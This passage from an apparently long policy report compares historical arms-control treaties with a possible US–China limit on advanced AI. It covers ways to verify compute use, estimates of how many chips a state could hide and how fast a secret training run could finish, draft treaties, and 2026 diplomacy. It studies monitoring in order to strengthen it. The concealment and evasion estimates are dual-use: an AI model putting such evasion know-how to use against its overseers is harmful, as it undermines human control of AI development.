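| Biological Weapons Convention, in force 1975 | Germ and toxin weapons | No inspectors | Still in force, but the Soviet Union broke it from the start | Cheating was easy to hide |
| INF Treaty, in force 1988 | American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, and inspectors until 2001 | Until 2019 | The United States left over a banned Russian missile |
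| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force 1997 | Poison gas and similar weapons | Inspectors at stockpiles and factories | Still in force, with some breaches | Major armies had little use for the weapons |
| Montreal Protocol, in force 1989 | Chemicals that destroy ozone | National reports and measurements of the air | Still in force | Substitutes, payments and the trade ban |

The Baruch Plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who would go first, the problem that Hobbes thought only an enforcer could solve. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the international authority was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed at the outset. The plan would also have removed the Security Council veto over punishing violators and sent inspectors into the Soviet Union, a closed country that did not test its own bomb until 1949.

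The Washington Naval Treaty needed no inspectors because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and British, French and American officials all thought nobody could build one secretly. The same powers failed to limit aircraft and armies. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and Britain refused inspections that would have exposed its military weakness, which its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". According to Coe and Vaynman, Britain feared that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise of protection. Navies meanwhile competed to build cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number, until another treaty in 1930.

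The United States gave up little by joining the Biological Weapons Convention, because President Nixon had already renounced such weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own weapons programme under the cover of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the government blamed on bad meat. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after scientists began to defect in 1989.

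In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection scheme for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and US defence research. This closely matches the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspections thorough enough to detect cheating also reveal too much to the other side.

The missiles banned by the INF Treaty travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss. In the early 1980s the United States therefore proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised that it could not accept them in its own factories. Under the eventual deal, inspectors watched a single missile factory with a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The inspectors would miss some violations, but both sides thought they would see enough.

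Detecting violations helps only if someone acts on them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States usually avoids confronting countries that violate a treaty because it wants to protect the treaty. The US response to Russia's violation of the INF Treaty partly supports this claim. The United States publicly accused Russia of the violation in 2014 but didn't leave the treaty until 2019. It spent part of that time trying to bring Russia back into compliance.

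The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar weakness. Its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Members may demand a short-notice inspection of any suspected site, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

Violations of the Montreal Protocol have been easier to deal with. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising since about 2012, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. China acted against the producers, and emissions fell.

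Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. According to the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours diplomacy, China usually stayed out of agreements to limit existing arsenals, but its forces were too small to undermine the limits. An AI treaty might likewise appeal to the United States and China if it kept other states from catching up, but those states would then have less reason to respect it.

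### Did the treaties change anything?

A treaty can last because it restrains its members or because it requires nothing new of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states often comply because the treaties they write require little change. The number of members that comply is therefore weak evidence of whether a treaty works.

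More than 190 countries have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only North Korea left in its first 50 years, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the American think tank CSIS. No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

Some members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) never wanted a bomb and signed willingly. Others wanted one but signed under pressure from allies, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then made it harder for them to build one. The treaty restrained only the second group, but the two groups look the same in the data. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* lists 13 statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear link.

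In the best attempt to measure whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restrains its members, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member. States hide their nuclear ambitions, so part of this gap may reflect what they already wanted. But members and non-members would have to have wanted quite different things to reverse the result, so the treaty probably did restrain some members.

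### How AI compares

Four features seem to help an agreement last, though a handful of famous treaties can't prove a rule.

| Agreement | Few parties? | Easy to see? | Low military value or a cheap substitute? | Slow path from cheating to advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Yes, five | Yes | No | Yes |
| INF Treaty | Yes, two | With inspectors | Yes, other missiles could reach the same targets | Yes |
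| Montreal Protocol | No | Yes, in the air | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No | Partly | Yes, for major armies | Mostly |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No | Partly | Only for states with a nuclear-armed ally | Usually |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | No | The two superpowers disagreed | Unclear |
| A limit on advanced AI | Yes, for now | Data centres yes, abilities no | Doubtful | Disputed |

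AI's main advantage for a lasting agreement is the small number of parties. The United States and China have the leading developers, and either could credibly threaten to race if the other did. This advantage will shrink as better algorithms let more countries build capable systems, and releasing a model's weights for anyone to download adds new parties immediately. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban and payments show how a treaty can work with many members, but such measures work best if negotiators put them in place before outsiders have much to gain by refusing to join.

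AI is less visible than the battleships of the 1920s but more visible than the aircraft. A very large data centre is hard to hide, but it looks much the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or running a shopping site. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a limit that inspectors can check today may become impossible to check.

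Inspection could also expose secrets. Many data centres belong to private companies and are far from any military base, so by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning they are safer to inspect. But they also hold model weights and research methods that a rival would like to steal, and some do work for armed forces and intelligence agencies. China would probably find foreign inspectors more threatening than the United States would, because its government keeps more secret. How well AI meets this condition depends largely on whether inspectors can confirm compliance without learning much else.

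AI's military value is the biggest obstacle to a lasting agreement between rival governments. Both governments expect AI to strengthen their armed forces and economies, and Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager found no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. However, a superintelligence that nobody could control would be useless as a weapon, and safer, weaker systems could provide many of the same economic benefits. These considerations would support an agreement only if both governments accepted them. The United States decided in 1969 that it could do without biological weapons, but the Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

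People disagree most about how quickly cheating could give a state an advantage. AI that improves itself could turn a small breach into a decisive lead within months, and a state could copy a stolen model in hours. But a state that cheats might need many chips. Rendall and colleagues also cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they have much effect. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence.

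Negotiators can set the limit well below the dangerous level, so that a cheat takes longer to reach that level. But both sides then have to give up more AI that would be useful, which makes them less willing to sign.

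## Checking whether a rival keeps a limit on AI development

A limit must be set below the dangerous level, and how far below depends on how soon each side would notice the other breaking it. Checking whether a rival keeps the limit is called verification. The *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt work on superintelligence, lists three things to find out about a rival: where its AI chips are, what they are computing, and what the resulting models can do.

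Limits on AI development are harder to check than limits on missiles. Inspectors can count missiles, which can't quickly be converted to another use. But a trained model is a file that its owner can easily copy, and chips that run models for customers one day can train a new model the next. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* notes that a rival would need logs or cryptographic records to learn what a data centre was used for.

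The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers compute one of the most promising things to check, because advanced AI requires it. A state could break a limit on compute by misusing declared chips or by using secret ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore treats monitoring known chips and searching for unknown ones as separate tasks.

### How long a secret training run takes

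Suppose a state hides 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. Training typically achieves about 40 per cent of that speed, so together the chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. They would reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold, in about 29 days, and 10²⁶, the threshold in American state laws, in about 290 days.

| Hidden chips | Power needed | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | What the site looks like if nobody disguises it |
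|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | 79 years | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | A building with cooling units like a hospital's |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | 290 days | A small building with oddly large cooling towers |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | 29 days | A large industrial plant |

If algorithms become ten times more efficient, the 10,000 chips can do in 29 days what used to take 290. Or the state can still take 290 days but use only 1,000 chips, which are much harder to detect. Such a gain takes about seven months on the fastest estimate Barnett cites.

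Breakout time is how long a party that abandons a limit needs to gain a decisive advantage. It includes the time needed to train a model, test it and put it to use. The party could save time by starting from a model that the agreement allows.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it detects | What secrets it exposes | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip accounting | Chips that factories made but nobody declared | How much compute each company and agency has | Partly built: researchers use public sources, but rivals share no register |
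| Satellite images | Large undeclared data centres | Little that rivals can't already see | Ready |
| Power records | Heavy, constant use of electricity | Some industrial and military activity | Ready if utilities cooperate |
| On-site inspection | Undeclared chips, altered equipment, banned work | Potentially anything in the building | Ready if states admit inspectors |
| Location checks built into chips | Chips that have left their registered site | Where the owner keeps its chips | Partly built |
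| Records and re-running | False reports about what chips computed | Very little if it works, but code and customers' data if it fails | Partly built, in pilots |
| Limits on links between chips | Attempts to join more chips than allowed | The layout of the data centre | Only proposed |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects of any size | Whatever the person knows | Proposed for AI, common elsewhere |

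### Finding the chips

New chips are fairly easy to account for. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count chips at the factory and track each one to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this to work for now, partly because governments could stop production at any factory they could not monitor.

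Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI has identified the sites of only about 15 per cent of the chips. Its search covered only large sites and public sources, so governments could do better.

Developers may also use chips they don't own. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports that a White House official accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. American prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with helping to send restricted chips to China, which he denies. A useful chip register would have to cover rented chips and the countries that host them.

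Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but gives off 10 megawatts of heat, so it needs cooling towers that few buildings of that size have. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, though the sample included only a few small ones.

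Power records become less useful at about the same size. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check each one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories draw power steadily day and night, as AI training does, so steady use justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that a site is training AI.

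A chip can help prove its location by answering a coded message from a computer at a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres. Nvidia developed optional software based on these response times in 2025. The Chip Security Act would make location tracking compulsory for advanced chips exported from the United States. A House committee approved it in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). The act would help catch smugglers, but China would have little reason to trust location data from American chips in an American data centre.

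Insiders can reveal a project too small to detect from outside. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests paying informants and offering asylum to them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects from their tips, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Such offers would probably work less well in a country that watches its scientists closely. The first defectors from the Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, came forward more than a decade after it began.

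### Seeing what the chips compute

Inspectors could go into a data centre, count the chips and question the staff. Unlike embedded evaluators, they would answer to a foreign government or an international body. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that such visits could begin immediately if states granted access. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors who could also search companies' data would make secret training extremely difficult. But rivals may refuse such access for the reasons Coe and Vaynman give.

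A more ambitious method would check the computing while keeping its content secret. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes how this could work between two states that expect each other to spy and cheat:

1. A device on the network cables copies the data entering and leaving a group of chips. It turns each block of data into a hash, a short code that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal them.
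2. The inspecting state receives the hashes, while the owner keeps the data.
3. The inspecting state later picks some hashes at random. The owner must put the matching data into a sealed computer system inside the data centre.
4. That system repeats the calculation. If the results match and the work was permitted, the inspecting state learns only that the sample passed.

A developer can also save snapshots of a model during training, so that inspectors can re-run only the steps between two snapshots instead of the whole run. Even a small sample can catch a developer that cheats repeatedly. If inspectors re-run one calculation in 1,000, a developer that falsifies 1,000 of them has a 63 per cent chance of being caught. If it falsifies 5,000, the chance is above 99 per cent.

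The hardest question is whose computers should repeat the calculation. A manufacturer can hide a flaw in a chip by slightly changing the chemistry of its silicon, which is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. According to the draft, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The draft therefore proposes that each state use its own computers in the sealed system, and that no result leave the system until the computers' outputs match. The two states would then need to trust only simple parts that both can inspect, such as a glass fibre that splits a signal in two.

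This method fails if chips can communicate by a route that the devices don't cover. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* explains that the devices must intercept all or nearly all communication with the chips. False alarms are another danger, because a mismatch may come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. If the states excuse every mismatch as a fault, cheats can use the same excuse, but if they treat each one as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, so they would have to agree in advance on how to investigate.

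Limiting how fast chips can send data to each other would prevent some training without anyone seeing the data. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, whereas chips used to answer customers' questions mostly send text. If a rule limited each rack of chips to 10 megabytes per second, sending one full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using encrypted connections to limit how many chips can work together.

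Newer training methods weaken such limits. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes a Google DeepMind method that cuts the data chips must exchange by a factor of about 100. That would shorten the 28 hours to 17 minutes. Clark also points out that such methods could let developers train powerful models across many scattered computers, whereas much AI policy assumes that training them requires large data centres.

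An inspector has to test a model to learn what it can do, and must also know that the developer is using the same model it submitted for testing. Comparing hashes of the models' weights can confirm this, because any change to the weights changes the hash. A matching hash doesn't show whether the test found everything the model can do.

### What the pilot projects have shown

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects under way in 2026 but gives no results for either. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that records network traffic and repeats calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its findings, including failures.

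Amodo has also tested a way to prove that a rack's memory has been wiped, so that nobody can keep a partly trained model there. An early attempt reportedly took about 24 hours, which is too slow for regular wiping, and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Nobody has yet shown publicly that re-running works across a full data centre or against a state determined to cheat.

Estimates of how soon verification could work are fairly optimistic. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, though some would need major investment in equipment. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. Plan A is a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control AI chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, contributed to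 the scenario and has recommended grants to groups building the equipment.

### How much a state could hide

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that investigators would fail to trace about a million existing chips, which sets a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They think searchers could find most undisguised sites with 10,000 chips or more. Searchers could not rule out an actively concealed state site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

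The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, has estimated how much AI compute China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before an agreement in 2029. The estimate is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute, with 80 per cent confidence, according to a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The median is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. The estimate assumes that China hides the chips competently and that the United States carries out its side of the plan well. It leaves out the chance of discovery after the agreement starts. The project's researchers say they remain very uncertain.

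In the breakout example, 1.5 million chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days. Yet Alexander reports that the project concluded a hidden 1.5 per cent of compute would take more than a decade to produce a decisive lead. A secret project would struggle to overtake the permitted ones because they would have far more compute. That is reassuring if the main danger is a rival's superiority, but less so if any system above a fixed level could escape control, because a secret project could then cause a disaster without overtaking anyone.

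### The pessimists' case

Pessimists argue that better algorithms will defeat any search for hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that this search will be the first part of verification to fail. Governments can lower the legal threshold as algorithms improve, but then they have to check many more buildings. Governments that limit chips will therefore eventually have to limit research too.

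Research is even harder to monitor. Many algorithmic innovations need only a few chips, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight chips. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers still need large clusters to test them. The number of people who can advance the leading models is also small, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Scher guesses that a ban backed by criminal penalties would cut total research effort to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level.

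Scher lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including resident auditors, searches of computers and software that screens research code. Some are not ready, and others, such as lie detectors, may never be reliable. All of them become less useful if AI systems take over the research, because a state can copy and hide an AI system far more easily than a human researcher. But closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

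Chips already in circulation become less of a problem over time if governments track new ones. A secret project could not easily replace chips that failed or add faster ones, so its share of the world's compute would shrink as declared data centres grew. Inspectors would still have to look for the old chips, because better algorithms could make them more dangerous.

### How good the checking must be

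Verification doesn't have to catch every violation. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that perfect verification is impossible and that the aim should be to make the risks and consequences of cheating serious enough that states prefer to comply. Rivals also have to discover cheating early enough to respond.

A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency can undo deterrence even if inspectors work as well as before, because a secret project can finish sooner. Suppose such a project has a 10 per cent chance of discovery each month. If it needs 290 days, it has a 63 per cent chance of discovery before it finishes. If it needs only 29 days, the chance is about 10 per cent. If discovery would harm the cheating state as much as success would benefit it, the slow project isn't worth trying but the fast one is. To deter the fast project, the harm from discovery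 would have to be more than nine times the benefit of success.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two countries that both keep installing chips, which lets a cheater catch up faster. In the paper's example, the follower starts six months behind and would at first need 12 months of secret work to catch the paused leader. After two years of pause, it would need only 5.7 months. Faster cheating requires more monitoring, and the agreement stops being worthwhile when the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the deal, which happens after about 19 months in the example. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

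Gan's figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and the cost of monitoring doesn't account for the secrets that monitoring would expose. But the model suggests that a pause in training would last longer if it also slowed the growth of compute. Countries might resist slowing that growth, because they could use the extra chips to run permitted models.

Even with better instruments, governments must also decide how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each visit was also a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection. An AI agreement could likewise cover large data centres and leave out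 small research projects.

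## International agreements on AI: proposals and what states have accepted

Even if the United States and China could check on each other, they would still have to decide how to respond when one of them broke a limit. Proposals for international agreements differ most on that response. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers 49 proposals for new bodies, some of which would only gather evidence or help governments agree on principles. The table compares five ways to enforce a limit.

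| Proposal | Who takes part | What it limits | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency on the nuclear model | Nearly all states | Large training runs that inspectors have not approved | The agency reports the state to a political body |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
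| Single joint project | A group of states | All advanced AI development outside the project | Each member shuts down such work on its own territory |
| Club | States that meet a common standard | AI development without adequate oversight | Loss of chips and export markets |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Rival powers, without a treaty | Any attempt to gain dominance through AI | Hacking, and in the last resort strikes on data centres |

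### An agency, a joint project or a club

In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. That agency can't punish violations itself, so its board reports them to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a response. After North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea tested a bomb.

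An AI agency of this kind could help restrain a smaller country that both leading powers wanted to stop. It could do little to restrain the leading powers, since either could veto a penalty. Its reports might still be useful because they would come from a third party rather than a rival, but each government would have to decide for itself how to respond.

A joint project would reduce the incentive to race by giving every member a share of the gains. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other such work and share the benefits. Locke's warning about an overly strong enforcer applies most directly to this proposal. Scientists from rival states would also learn each other's methods by working together, so a state that left the project could use that knowledge to race from a much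 better position than before.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposed a club that relies on trade. An organisation would certify countries instead of companies, and members could refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries and ban imports of goods made with those countries' AI. These restrictions resemble the trade ban in the Montreal Protocol and have the advantage that members can enforce them without threatening to use force.

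But the plan covers only civilian AI, so a military project could continue. The offer of chips is also less attractive to a country building its own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy with a licence, while it tried to develop its own chip industry (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thought China was probably many years behind, so access to the very best chips might still tempt it.

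### A treaty to halt work on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a proposed treaty. The United States and China would run it through an executive council that could later admit other powerful states. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold, and require developers to get approval for runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the proposed maximum. People could still use existing models and build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

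Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored building. At 40 per cent of full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so small groups of chips pose little danger at first.

Better algorithms would change this, so the treaty would also ban some research. If efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the compute needed to match a model trained at today's upper limit would fall below the approval threshold in a little over four years. Efficiency can also jump suddenly, as it did when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

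Members would deny chips to countries outside the treaty. If a country worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then use other means to disrupt the project. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably pursue what people want) and broadly agreed that their methods worked.

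Scher and colleagues accept the objection that neither government would sign, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They also respond to the fear that the tracking of chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments, arguing that without a treaty, as few as one to ten people might control superintelligence. That would be worse, but a government could abuse its new surveillance powers even if nobody was close to building superintelligence.

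The draft treaty's halt is meant to begin before AI can automate much of AI research, because a later treaty would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. But AI is already speeding up that research, as Amodei noted in his call for pacing, so even a treaty signed now might need the more intrusive controls that the draft was meant to avoid.

### Deterrence by sabotage

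*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals can restrain each other without a treaty. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

They argue that one state's superintelligence would endanger every other state, whether or not its maker kept control of it, so rivals have good reason to stop such a project. They also think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. Hackers could quietly spoil a training run, or missiles could destroy a data centre. A state that expects this response gains nothing by trying for dominance.

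Hendrycks and colleagues believe the AI powers are already in roughly this position. To make it more stable, they want states to tell one another how they would respond to each kind of provocation, build data centres far from cities, and make them more transparent.

Timing makes deterrence by threat of sabotage harder than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a saboteur must act before the rival succeeds and guess when that will be. Suppose a state thinks war would be as bad as its rival's victory, and that sabotage would stop the rival half the time. If the rival's project seems to have a 20 per cent chance of success, sabotage cuts the chance of defeat by 10 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of causing a war is below 10 per cent. If the project seems to have an 80 per cent chance, sabotage is worthwhile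 up to a 40 per cent chance of war. The threat is therefore most believable late in the project, when there is least time to check whether the state's fear is justified.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider deterrence promising, especially if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance seems close. But they expect it to slow AI development, not stop it permanently, and they warn of military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attacks alone, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable. Better security, which developers also need to keep terrorists from stealing their models, could therefore make war more likely.

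Joint control of AI chips, as in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, might give each side a less violent way to stop the other. It would work only on chips that both sides knew about, so either side might still need to sabotage a secret project.

### What the United States and China have agreed

By early December 2026, governments had accepted none of these five arrangements. The table lists the main steps they had taken or proposed since September.

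| Step | Who accepted it | What it obliges them to do |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue on AI, September | Both governments | Hold another meeting in November |
| US–China channel for AI incidents, September | Both governments | Set it up, with no published deadline |
| Talks in Shenzhen, November | Both presidents, though the accounts differ | Keep people involved in military decisions, according to Bessent |
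| Call for control of frontier models, September | 22 leaders | Nothing |
| Manchester Compact, proposed in November | Nobody yet | Nothing |
| Geneva decision on autonomous weapons, November | Parties to a UN weapons convention | Work on an international instrument for two years |

During Xi's visit to Washington in September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, in which the two countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits", and to establish a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said at the White House that it must always remain under human control (AFP's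 *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue as part of their trade talks and held a first session before the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Because the same two officials negotiate over tariffs, a bargain could be easier to reach, but a trade dispute could also interrupt the AI talks. The current tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027.

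Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites China's state news agency, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese account covers more than military AI, but it is an appeal with no specific promise. According to Voice of America, the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

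Bessent's own descriptions also differ. In the same interview, he said both sides had agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. Under that version, an army could let drones choose their own targets once a person had launched the operation. The agreement would still go further than the one between Xi and President Biden in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons (KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024)). Neither agreement limits how fast the two countries develop AI.

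Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips outside China. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* points out that Trump may also find it harder to keep promises to Xi because Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

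### What other governments have offered

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when AI passed certain levels of ability. The institution would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the signatories proposed no penalties.

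The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the statement (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). The signatories still have some leverage. The European Commission can fine developers or restrict their sales under the AI Act, and the Netherlands hosts ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. The signatories could act as a club and make access to chips or markets depend on safety standards, but their statement doesn't commit them to do so.

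Britain has proposed an agreement among the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes that it will adopt a "Manchester Compact" when he hosts its summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
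- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until late 2027 to act (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

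G20 declarations don't bind governments, and members usually adopt them by consensus. The United States stayed away from the 2025 summit in Johannesburg and refused to join its declaration, according to Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. In September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as quoted in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If he keeps to that view, the UK's Burnham will have to choose between a compact weak enough for Trump to sign and one without the United States, the leading country in AI.

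China and the United States disagree about where to negotiate AI agreements as well as what to negotiate. China prefers bodies with wide membership, and in 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials said could be based in Shanghai. The United States rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies (Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025)).

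The parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed in Geneva on 21 November to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human input. Campaigners had wanted them to negotiate a binding treaty within one year (Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026)). Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, and the parties settled on "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

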